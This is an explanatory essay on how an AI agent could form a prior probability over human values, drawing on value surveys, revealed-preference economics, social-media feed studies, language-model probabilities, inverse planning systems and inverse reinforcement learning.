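Surveys avoid part of this problem because researchers ask people about values they might never bring up themselves. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) uses surveys in which people rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi averaged the ratings for most of these values into scores for ten broad types. Their data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and about 19,000 students in 54.

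Benevolence, which includes helpfulness and honesty, came first in all three sets of samples. Self-direction and universalism followed, and power came last. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each sample's ratings with the average of the other samples in its set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

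The survey helps with a comparison that counts of texts could not settle. Respondents rated universalism, which includes social justice and equality, above power, which includes wealth, so the survey favours statements like the injustice note over ones like the shareholder note. A lawyer who drafts a charter about shareholder returns may well value helpfulness most in private. But the respondents rated principles for their own lives, and someone might want a powerful agent to follow quite different ones.

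Schwartz and Bardi also tested whether the choice of questionnaire items affected the ranking, which is the survey version of the problem with the ten wordings. Twenty times, they randomly divided the items for each type into two shorter questionnaires. The two versions correlated at 0.82 on average, after a correction for length. In three-quarters of the divisions, no type moved more than two places from its usual rank. This suggests that the broad order doesn't depend much on the choice of items, although neighbouring types can swap places.

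The choice of reference class matters even when the class is humanity. The black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Their mean correlation with the overall ranking was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students, but they agreed closely with one another, at 0.92 and 0.94. Schwartz and Bardi think that some unreliable data from the region explain part of the difference, but not why these samples consistently shared a different order. In a newer comparison, *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, the Finnish, Estonian and Portuguese samples ranked values very similarly (0.89 to 0.93), while the Bulgarian sample matched them much less well (0.58 to 0.66).

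Averages also don't show how few people may share a top priority. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* classified respondents in two rounds of the European Social Survey by the type of value they put first. Universalism came first for 32.0 per cent of people in Finland and 2.0 per cent in Lithuania. The share who put power first was highest in Russia, at 1.9 per cent. The share who fitted no type ranged from 18.7 per cent in Sweden to 54.0 per cent in Israel. So a survey could support a low prior for "seek power above all" almost anywhere in Europe, but the prior for "protect everyone's welfare above all" would depend on the country.

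People may say they hold admirable values without acting on them. Schwartz and Bardi reply that these ratings relate in the expected ways to voting, purchases, cooperation and other behaviour in many countries. This is good evidence that the ratings are meaningful, but it mostly shows that people who rate a value highly act on it more than people who do not. They may still not usually act on it when it conflicts with something else. Respondents can also rate nearly everything as important. The coin task in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) makes participants choose by having them divide exactly ten coins among the kinds of post they want to see.

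### What behaviour adds, and what it confuses

People's actions reveal many values that they rarely put into words. For example, they leave burning buildings and look both ways before crossing a road. Actions also show how people trade one value against another, such as how much extra rent someone will pay for a shorter journey to work. A statement like "Minimize injustice and unnecessary suffering" doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

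Economists call the preferences that would explain a person's choices revealed preferences. They often assume that these are also the person's normative preferences, which represent the person's real interests. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, describe several situations in which the two differ. In one example, four American companies changed whether new employees were enrolled in the retirement savings plan by default. When employees had to sign up, between 25 and 43 per cent were in the plan six months after being hired. When they were enrolled automatically and could opt out, between 86 and 96 per cent were. Someone who inferred values from counts of actions would conclude that the value people place on saving had at least doubled, though only the default had changed.

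Mistaken beliefs can also make behaviour a misleading guide to values. In surveys, workers on average described their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. A worker who puts all her savings into those shares may therefore misunderstand the risk rather than want it.

Temptation can even make the same person reveal opposite preferences. Beshears and colleagues consider an investment that takes away 4 units of satisfaction and brings 6 units one period later. The investor gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. When she plans the investment, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so it is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1 and she intends to make it. When the time comes, the loss is immediate and the investment is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so she backs out. An agent would reach opposite conclusions about whether she wants to invest depending on whether it counted her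 plans or her actions. The same problem arises with a daily smoker who wants to quit, an example in Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*.

Constraints on people's choices are perhaps the easiest of these to overlook. A person who never flies may dislike flying or may be unable to afford a ticket. Counting actions across a population would therefore give extra weight to the values of people with the money and freedom to act on them.

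Social media provides some of the best data on the difference between what people do and what they say they want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users. One contained the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, based on predicted engagement. The other contained the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then said, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

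Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations, although Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. These differences are small, so engagement was still of some use as a guide to what people said they wanted. It was least reliable for angry and partisan material, where a mistake about values could do more damage.

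*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) professed with the values in the posts they saw. The average rank correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the users followed and −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted. The result also depended on which action the researchers counted. Democrats' professed values correlated at 0.41 with their reposts but at −0.07 with their replies. For Republicans, the correlations were 0.28 for reposts and 0.06 for replies.

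Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts in order to argue with them, though they had few replies to study and did not test this explanation directly. If they are right, counting replies as approval repeats the mistake with the paperclips, where a warning counted as approval. Choosing between reposts and replies would also be another choice of reference class.

### What people would endorse on reflection

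We can't assume that what people say is their considered view and that they act differently only out of weakness. In the same study of Twitter, Milli and colleagues reordered the posts by what users said they wanted to see. The selection became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side. The proportion of posts hostile to the other side stayed about the same. Users might have stood by that selection after a long discussion, but we can't tell from a quick survey answer.

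People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants on average ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting AI help with their writing, but it barely predicted their choices. The effort a task required was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of about 0.60. Participants ranked effort only slightly below urgency (an average rank of 2.18, compared with 2.06), so their more serious error was treating urgency as important.

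Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Watching the addict take the drug doesn't show which desire should count, and neither does asking, because the addict can truthfully report both. A rule such as "the desire about desires wins" would be a normative assumption, which means that it links behaviour or speech to values in a way that observation alone cannot establish. In economics, Beshears and colleagues similarly conclude that even a complete model of someone's behaviour, including mistakes, needs separate axioms to identify which parts of it represent the person's real interests.

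Choosing to count charity statements, survey answers or purchases already involves a normative assumption, so the designer can't avoid one by collecting more data. But with several kinds of data, the agent can find where they conflict and lower its confidence there.

### Leaving room for what nobody has written

The lake note has a count of zero in the charities column. If the agent took this to mean a probability of zero, the note's prior odds would also be zero. Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio, so no evidence could raise them, not even a signed confession from the author.

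Statisticians deal with this by smoothing, which moves a little probability from what they have seen to what they haven't. The simplest method adds one to every count. The charity counts of 300, 2, 0 and 0 become 301, 3, 1 and 1, and the lake note gets a probability of 1/306, or about 0.3 per cent.

This works badly on a long list. If the list also contained a million arbitrary goals that no charity had ever mentioned, adding one to every count would leave the injustice note with a probability of about 0.03 per cent. Adding 0.000003 instead would give the million goals a combined probability of about 1 per cent. The amount added determines how much influence the arbitrary goals have, and a count of zero doesn't help us choose that amount.

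A standard method called Good–Turing estimation uses the data to estimate the combined probability of all the goals missing from the list. If 30 of the 1000 statements express a goal that appears only once, roughly 3 per cent of further statements from the same source should express a goal that is new to the list. The method does not show how to divide this 3 per cent among the new goals, and it describes only what charities are likely to write next.

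Dividing it equally would be a mistake, because descriptions with a count of zero are missing for different reasons. "Keep the air breathable" might be missing from the mission statements because everyone takes it for granted, and the lake note because nobody wants it.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers a way to tell them apart. He is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health, and from what scorpions do. An agent could use the same reasoning to give breathable air a high probability and plastic-covered lakes a very low one. A language model might also supply such estimates without an explicit count. de Font-Reaulx thinks that this kind of inference matters most for catastrophes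 that have never happened, because people have had no chance to show by their behaviour what they think of them.

### From a sentence to a utility function

At this point the designer has a probability for each value description, but the formula for choosing actions needs one for each utility function. The connection is:

P(U) = Σ_d P(d) × P(U | d)

Here d is a value description, P(d) is its probability, and P(U | d) is the probability that an author who wrote d meant the utility function U. Counting texts estimates only P(d).

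The note "Minimize injustice and unnecessary suffering" leaves much to P(U | d). It doesn't specify how much suffering is worth accepting to prevent an injustice, whether animals count, or whether preventing a birth is an acceptable way to prevent suffering. If the agent gives a tenth of the note's 0.60 probability to a literal reading under which an empty world is best, that reading has a probability of 0.06, six times that of the lake note.

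Sotala doubts that a utility function can represent human values adequately. It records which outcomes a person prefers but not why, so it gives no guidance when circumstances change. De Font-Reaulx makes a related objection with the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu. A utility function can score both outcomes highly, but it can't represent that she wants the vaccine in order to avoid flu. If the vaccine stopped working, an agent that knew only the scores might still try to get her vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx proposes a network that records how a person believes one outcome contributes to another, from which the agent could recalculate the vaccine's value.

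Sotala illustrates the importance of reasons with a case from American law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Under that rule, every long aeroplane flight would have been a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. According to Sotala, the rule changed because the new one took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. An agent that had counted legal texts from before the aeroplane would have given the old rule a very high probability, but the count would not have shown that landowners could lose control of the airspace without losing much that they cared about.

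## Do language models provide a usable prior over values?

A designer who wants base rates for value descriptions may not have to count anything. A language model is a program that has learned, from a vast amount of text, to give every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Multiplying these gives a probability for any sentence:

P(sentence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

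Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to what human authors wrote next. A well-trained model should therefore assign a much higher probability to "minimize injustice and unnecessary suffering" than to a plan to cover the lakes with bags. In that sense, the model contains a prior over value descriptions. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute the prior probability of a particular description, even though nobody has written out the full list.

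This removes two difficulties with counting. A language model gives a small probability even to a sentence that no one has written, so there are no zero counts to correct. The prompt can also select the reference class, since "Our charity exists to" and "The directors of this company shall" lead to very different continuations. If the prompt leaves the author's identity open, the model's prediction in effect averages over the kinds of author who might have written it. The designer did the same calculation by hand with charities, companies and writers about AI, but in a language model the training text determines how much weight each kind of author gets.

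The model still learns from what people write, so it inherits reporting bias and the confusion between using a statement and mentioning it. Most large models have probably been trained on text that quotes Bostrom, and a prompt about a sealed envelope may well make the lake note more likely than it would be from any sincere author. The model's sentence probabilities also give only P(d), the probability of a description, and don't show which utility function the author had in mind.

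A designer can read out the prior by scoring sentences, asking for a judgement or sampling.

### Scoring sentences

Suppose every token in a note has a probability of one in ten. A six-token note then has a probability of one in a million, and a nine-token note one in a billion. The shorter note is 1000 times as probable only because of its length. Rare words also lower a note's probability. Replacing "injustice" with "iniquity" could make a note a hundred times less probable without changing what its author wants.

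These probabilities are reasonable for betting on the exact words in the envelope, since a particular long sentence is usually less likely to be there than a particular short one. But it is a mistake to treat the probability of a string of words as the probability of the value it expresses.

Different wordings of the same value make this worse. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they mean the same thing. In a multiple-choice test, a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one because unlisted synonyms take some of its probability. If company lawyers use a few stock phrases for shareholder returns, while people express concern about suffering in hundreds of ways, scoring one sentence for each value will favour shareholder returns.

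A common correction for length is to average the log probabilities of the tokens instead of summing them. This overcorrects for long, predictable text. In a paragraph of legal boilerplate, almost every word is easy to predict from the words before it, so the average is high, but few people would expect to find that paragraph in the envelope.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for rival wordings by, in effect, dividing each answer's probability after the full question by its probability after a bare prompt for the same kind of task. This makes sense for an exam, where an answer shouldn't win just because it is a common phrase, but it is the wrong correction for a prior over values because it removes the base rate that the designer wanted. Suppose that after the words "The note says", the injustice note has a probability of one in a billion and the lake note one in a quadrillion. Adding a description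 of the author doubles the injustice note's probability and triples the lake note's. The lake note then has the higher corrected score, 3 against 2, although it is still more than 600,000 times less probable. By Bayes' rule, the corrected score is proportional to the probability of the author's description given the note, which is a likelihood.

It is better to add the wordings together. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as follows:

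competition = Σ over answers of [P(all wordings of the answer) − P(the listed wording)]

To avoid competition between synonyms, we would compare the full sets of synonyms and pick the most probable set. According to the paper, competition can't change the result if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two listed answers. For example, if two listed answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, the gap is 0.25 and all other strings share 0.15, so the second answer would lose even if the whole remainder belonged to it. Three exact sentences from an envelope are far from meeting this condition because nearly all the probability lies on other strings. Someone would therefore have to collect the wordings and decide which ones mean the same, which was already a problem when the designer was counting texts.

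### Asking for a judgement

The designer could instead show a model the three notes and ask how probable each one is. Length and rival wordings should then matter much less. *AutoElicit* uses a language model to obtain priors for simple predictive models in fields such as healthcare. These priors can substantially reduce error compared with uninformative ones. Researchers in those fields can check a prior against real outcomes, but there is no comparable record of correct human values.

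A model's answer may also depend on details that should not matter. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models to choose between pairs of items. They used four wordings of each question, showed each pair in both orders and gave the items random labels, because earlier work had found that wording, order and labels could all bias the choice. Models also typically avoid some questions, such as predictions of election results and personal futures, as Zhu and Griffiths (2024) note in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*.

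### Sampling, and a chain of guesses

Another approach is to have the model write the note a thousand times, group the results by meaning and count each group, so that different wordings of the same idea are counted together. This finds common hypotheses quickly but measures rare ones poorly. A thousand samples would probably contain no lake note, for example, so its estimated probability would again be zero.

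Zhu and Griffiths sample more indirectly, using iterated learning, which psychologists had already used on people. To estimate GPT-4's prior over men's lifespans, they gave it a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then drew a random age between 1 and the answer, presented it as the current age, and asked again. They ran 100 of these chains for 12 rounds each and used the final answers as the estimate.

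The method works because each answer combines the age in the prompt with GPT-4's general assumptions about lifespans, which are its prior. Each random draw loses some information about the chain's starting point, but the prior affects every answer. If the model draws its answers in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and the experimenter generates new data in the way the model assumes, the answers eventually follow the prior. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

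Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's priors looked much like human ones for the strength of causes, the bias of coins and six everyday quantities, including cake baking times. They compared graphs by eye because the human data were available only as figures. The reigns of the Pharaohs were an exception, as people overestimate these and GPT-4 gave more appropriate answers. The recovered priors also predicted GPT-4's separate judgements about causes a little better than a uniform prior did. The correlations were 0.86 against 0.85 for causes that produce an effect, and 0.79 against 0.72 for causes that prevent one, although a second measure showed slightly less error for the uniform prior in the preventive case.

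None of these tasks was about values, and the coin result may be an artefact. GPT-4 was given the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. Its answers drifted towards nearly all heads or nearly all tails, as people's do. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) ask why a model would assume that coins are completely biased, and show that a program with no built-in assumption about coins could produce the same pattern.

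Suppose a program always predicts the proportion of heads it has just seen, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. The experimenter then generates the next ten flips with a 70 per cent chance of heads, which might give 8 heads, then 9 and 10 in later rounds. After 10 heads the program predicts 100, and every later flip is heads. Every such chain of flips and predictions eventually gets stuck at all heads or all tails, and 70 per cent of the chains that began with 7 heads get stuck at heads. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior".

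They test this by changing the starting point. A real prior should come out the same, while the program's results will depend on where it starts. Of six models, GPT-4o mini behaved like the program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave stable answers, and the two Claude models favoured roughly fair coins. GPT-4o ended at all heads wherever it started, but only because it avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could not get stuck at all tails. Gemma 2 2B showed the reverse. So a stable answer can still come from the procedure. On life expectancy, all six models converged to similar distributions whatever the starting point.

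The method could be extended to values. An experimenter would describe something a person did, ask the model what the person values most, generate an action for someone with that value, and ask again. Generating the action would require a planner, an assumed rule for how people turn values into behaviour, including their mistakes, whereas for coins a textbook formula gives the probability of each set of flips. If the rule were wrong, the chain could settle on the wrong prior without any sign of the error.

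### Letting Bayes' rule do the updating

Several systems use the language model for only part of the inference. It generates hypotheses about what someone wants, or scores how well an action fits each hypothesis, and ordinary code does the Bayesian arithmetic. This approach builds on inverse planning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour by assuming a model of how they plan.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tests the idea with a scenario in which a person is looking for lunch. The person walks away from an open Chinese restaurant, reaches a room from which they can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food, even though a Mexican restaurant is also open. The sensible conclusion is that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

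GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, and each started with a probability of 5 per cent. When GPT-4o estimated the probability of the moves under each hypothesis separately and a Bayesian update followed, the correct hypothesis rose to 48.4 per cent. When GPT-4o went through the same steps in a single prompt, the correct hypothesis reached 11.9 per cent. When asked directly for the final probabilities, GPT-4o gave it 1.2 per cent, which is worse than keeping the initial 5 per cent. In a version where the Japanese restaurant was open and the person walked away from it, the first method correctly gave the same hypothesis only 0.3 per cent.

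On a benchmark of 300 scenes of people searching for things in a flat, the system identified the person's goal 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 34.0 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 74.0 per cent for people. Another test covered constraints on people's choices, which make counts of behaviour misleading. Alice, a simulated office worker, has tastes that include Thai and Indian food, but in three out of four scenes she eats something else because of illness or a lack of options. The system assigned a combined probability of 0.371 to tastes for Thai and Indian food. Prompted directly, the model assigned them 0.047 and assigned 0.622 to a liking for plain or comfort food.

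Gelpí and colleagues gave all 20 hypotheses the same starting probability, so their main restaurant results provide little evidence about the language model's own prior. Raising the correct hypothesis from 5 to 48.4 per cent takes a likelihood ratio of about 18. If its prior had been 0.5 per cent, evidence of that strength would have raised it to only about 8 per cent. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, which the system could then entrench.

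Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) give the language model a larger role in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. Their system, LIRAS, uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn a description and some pictures into a small program containing the rules of the situation and the goals a person might have. A separate inference engine then calculates the probabilities. In one task, a student walks around a campus choosing a food truck. In another, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. The table gives the correlations with average human judgements about these characters.

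| What people judged | LIRAS | OpenAI o3 | GPT-4o | LIRAS without the inference engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs about the trucks | 0.80 | 0.52 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Student's food preferences | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Value of packages to the astronaut | 0.87 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cost of terrain to the astronaut | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.17 | −0.08 |

In the last column, Gemini wrote the program but had to estimate the answers itself, which removed most of the benefit. The o3 model did slightly better than LIRAS on the cost of terrain. In five maze games with keys and gems, it scored close to LIRAS except when the instructions allowed a key to open several doors, where it scored 0.52 and LIRAS 0.75. These models are now well behind the frontier, so the gaps may have narrowed. LIRAS also uses a uniform prior over goals, works only on grids, and needs a written list of the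 possible actions. A high correlation means that its inferences match people's, which may themselves be wrong about the student.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, come closer to using a language model to set a prior. Their robot scores its plans by a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from traffic cones and from puddles, and has to learn the weights a person would want. The person pushes the robot off its course and says something like "Stay far from the cones!" A push away from a cone may also be a push towards a puddle, so on its own it is ambiguous. The language model decides which features the remark is about, suggests how much to change their weights, and states its confidence. For each feature, the update is:

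new weight = old weight + [s / (Ls + 1)] × effect of the push + [1 / (Ls + 1)] × suggested change

Here s is the uncertainty about the suggestion, and L is how strongly the prior resists a change in the weight, which is lower for features the remark is about. With L at 1 and s at 0.1, the suggestion gets about 91 per cent of the influence and the push gets 9 per cent. If the remark is vague and s rises to 9, the push gets 90 per cent.

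In a simulated road scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 for QuickLAP and 0.59 for a method that used only the push. For a simulated robot arm carrying an object past an obstacle, the errors were 0.044 and 0.102. A version of QuickLAP that left the push out of the formula but still described it to the language model did about as well in these simulations (0.043 for the arm), and 12 expert users in a pilot study got similar results from both versions. With 15 non-expert drivers, who often said things like "move to the right lane" that didn't correspond directly to the robot's features, the full version had significantly lower error than either alternative. These drivers also preferred the full version overall, though they did not find it significantly easier to use.

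QuickLAP's prior starts from the robot's current weights and controls which of them can easily change. It doesn't represent what people generally want. Together, the three systems are good evidence that language models can supply hypotheses and likelihoods, and that leaving the arithmetic to code often helps. But a restaurant test has a short list of hypotheses and a known answer. An agent inferring what humanity values would have neither, and its evidence would probably be much less decisive, so its prior would matter far more than in any of these experiments.

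### Models that update without help

One alternative is to train the language model itself to update its probabilities. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three new flights, then sees which one the user wanted. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price.

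The study compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google: one with no extra training on the task, one trained on the flights that users chose, and one trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses. The imitator made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on users' choices. The version without extra training was close to the one in three expected by chance. Imitation probably worked better because the user's choice in the early rounds often depends on preferences that nobody could have worked out yet, while the ideal assistant's guess reflects what the evidence supports.

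Tsvilodub and colleagues then decoded probabilities for the user's preferences from the activity of the models' middle layers, more accurately in the imitator. To test whether a model was using these probabilities, they injected different ones and checked whether its recommendation changed when it should. The imitator scored 0.77 on this test, and the version trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance.

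They also calculated expected utility explicitly from the decoded probabilities. This raised the agreement of the version trained on true choices by 9 percentage points, to 78 per cent, but the imitator's by only 2, to 86 per cent. So the imitator's answers already made good use of its information about the user, while the other version contained information that its answers did not use.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to obtain a prior by asking, because the answer a model gives as most probable may be worse than one decoded from it. But decoding works here because the researchers know the correct probabilities and can train the decoder on them, which they could not do for human values. The simulated users' choices are also unusually informative because, except in tests with deliberate noise, they always pick the flight that suits them best.

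### Whose values come out

A prior learned from text gives the most weight to the values of the people who wrote most of it. Three studies from 2023 tested the models of the time. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues) compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found substantial mismatches with the public. Training on human feedback had moved some models towards the views of liberal and well-educated people. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus and colleagues) used international surveys and found that one model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. *Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues) found that the more a population differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled that population's.

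Surveys have shown that people in different regions rank their values differently. An agent that used a language model's prior would be best at guessing the values of people who resemble those who wrote the model's training text, and might be confidently wrong about others.

Comparing averages can also hide inconsistent preferences within a single model. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking can produce all three choices. Chawla and colleagues also found more of these inconsistencies than independent random noise around one ranking could explain.

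A mixture of rankings can produce them. Suppose a model answers a third of the time according to the ranking A, B, C, a third according to B, C, A, and a third according to C, A, B. It will then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many rankings each model's choices required, giving less weight to rare ones. On the car dilemmas the answer was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 1.93 for Gemma 3 12B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Data from human participants gave 2.57. (The method becomes less reliable at around five rankings, so the DeepSeek figure is uncertain.)

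A value learner might need several rankings, because a prior over values is a mixture of hypotheses. A model that always follows one ranking has lost information about how people disagree. Gemma 4's choices fit a single ranking best, so they may be a poor guide to the range of human opinion on whom a car should hit.

But a model can have several rankings without having captured that range. Chawla and colleagues also asked which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, and DeepSeek-R1's answers needed 4.08 rankings. Half-lives don't depend on anyone's values, so some of the apparent variety probably comes from ignorance or inconsistent guessing. We can't tell how much from the car dilemmas alone.

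### Predicting people and answering as an assistant

A model's own choices are different from the prior that an agent needs. Companies usually build an assistant by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to give answers that people approve of. To continue a dictator's diary accurately, the base model has to predict cruel sentences, but the assistant may refuse to write them or write something kinder. The base model's probabilities more closely reflect what people write about their values than the assistant's choices do, because those choices show how the assistant itself tends to behave.

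Asking an assistant "Which person should be sacrificed?" reveals its own disposition, while asking "Which person would most people in Brazil sacrifice?" calls for a prediction that researchers could check against Brazilian answers. A model could predict those answers well even if it would choose differently itself. In the car dilemmas, the researchers asked models to choose and compared their choices with human ones. A mismatch there may mean that a model would predict people's choices poorly, or only that its own choices differ from theirs.

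Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, studied these dispositions through polite speech. In their scenarios, someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and asks what the speaker thought of it. The language model chooses among eight replies, which are four descriptions and their negations. The researchers then fit a formula from psychology that explains the choice using three weights, for being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. People who want to be both honest and kind often choose an indirect reply, such as saying the cake was "not amazing".

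Prompting models to be informative or to be kind moved their weights in the expected direction, but more sharply than the same goals moved people's. A short instruction can therefore considerably change the values an assistant appears to have, so a prior inferred from its choices would depend on the prompt.

Murthy and colleagues also followed eight smaller models through additional training, using every combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The largest changes in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The starting model and its original training text seemed to affect the final result more than the feedback or the method did. This gives some support to the hope that an assistant still contains its base model's picture of people, but all eight began from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment can't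 show how much of that picture the earlier training had changed. The experiment is also limited by its use of cakes as a subject, since they are easier to judge than justice.

The scenarios suggest a way to separate a model's predictions about people from its own dispositions. Murthy and colleagues ask the question in the third person, about what a named speaker would say, and also in the first and second person, but they average the three versions when comparing models with human participants. A researcher could instead score the third-person answers separately against what people really say, and check whether they lean towards the model's first-person answers where those differ from people's. Running the same test on a base model and on the assistant made from it would show whether the assistant's training had made it worse at predicting people it doesn't resemble.

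The designer should want a prediction of what the note in the envelope says. Suppose company directors would write the shareholder note 40 per cent of the time, but an assistant trained to avoid putting profit first assigns it a probability of only 5 per cent. If a director did write that note, the agent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 just to raise the probability to 40 per cent.

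People shaped the assistant's dispositions by approving some answers and rejecting others, which makes those dispositions more tempting to use when there is no letter. But a rating made in a few seconds is closer to a quick survey response than to a considered view of what a powerful agent should do.

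## Can enough evidence correct a wrong prior?

Evidence can often correct a wrong prior, and it may not take much. Suppose an agent starts with odds of a million to one against the true value hypothesis, then makes independent observations that are each twice as likely under that hypothesis as under its rival. Each observation doubles the odds in favour of the true hypothesis. After 20 observations, those odds have grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so the agent considers the true hypothesis slightly more probable than its rival. A prior a thousand times worse would take only ten more observations to overcome.

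Real evidence sometimes favors the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the agent asks yes-or-no questions whose answer is "yes" two-thirds of the time if the hypothesis is true and one-third of the time if its rival is true. Each "yes" doubles the odds and each "no" halves them, so if the hypothesis is true, three answers produce one net doubling on average. The agent needs about 60 answers instead of 20, which is still very few for a system that can read millions of documents.

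This recovery requires the true hypothesis to start with a probability above zero, because multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero. The agent must also have the likelihoods right. If 20 newspapers print the same press release, they count as one observation, so the odds should change by a factor of 2 rather than a million. If the agent mistakes evidence against a hypothesis for evidence in its favor, for instance by counting replies as approval when people are replying to argue, 20 observations will turn odds of a million to one against the truth into about a trillion to one.

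The hypotheses must also predict different evidence. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they both assign the same probability to each possible set of observations. The likelihood ratio between them is then always 1, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds no matter how much the agent observes.

Even the envelope has this problem on a small scale. In the earlier example, a tenth of the injustice note's probability went to a literal reading under which an empty world is best. An author would have written the same sentence with either reading in mind, so opening the envelope to see the wording doesn't change the 9 to 1 odds between them. The author might still reveal the intended reading by, for example, objecting when somebody proposes the empty world. But when an agent infers values from behaviour alone, some rival hypotheses make the same predictions about everything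 a person could ever do.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each state of the world or each action. The learner looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with somebody's policy and tries to infer the reward function behind it.

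Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the function that assigns zero reward to everything, because every policy is optimal under it, whether the policy is a nurse's or a burglar's. Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule to choose among the candidates, and preferred reward functions under which the observed policy clearly beats the alternatives.

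Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single answer with a probability distribution. They give the example of a world with four states in which an expert keeps returning to three of them. The reward could plausibly lie at any of the three, and a method that names only one of them conceals the doubt. In their version, the agent starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it using this likelihood:

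P(action | state, R) ∝ exp(α × Q)

Here R is a reward function, and Q is the expected total reward under R from taking the action and then acting optimally. The number α represents confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. If α is 1 and one action's Q is 2 units higher than another's, the expert is about 7 times (e²) as likely to choose the action with the higher Q.

Under the zero function, nothing has any value, so the formula predicts that someone with two options will choose between them at random. The probability that they choose the first option ten times in a row is then only 1 in 1024, whereas a reward function that strongly favoured that option would make this nearly certain. The agent can therefore reject the zero function after seeing such choices, but only because it has assumed that people choose better options more often.

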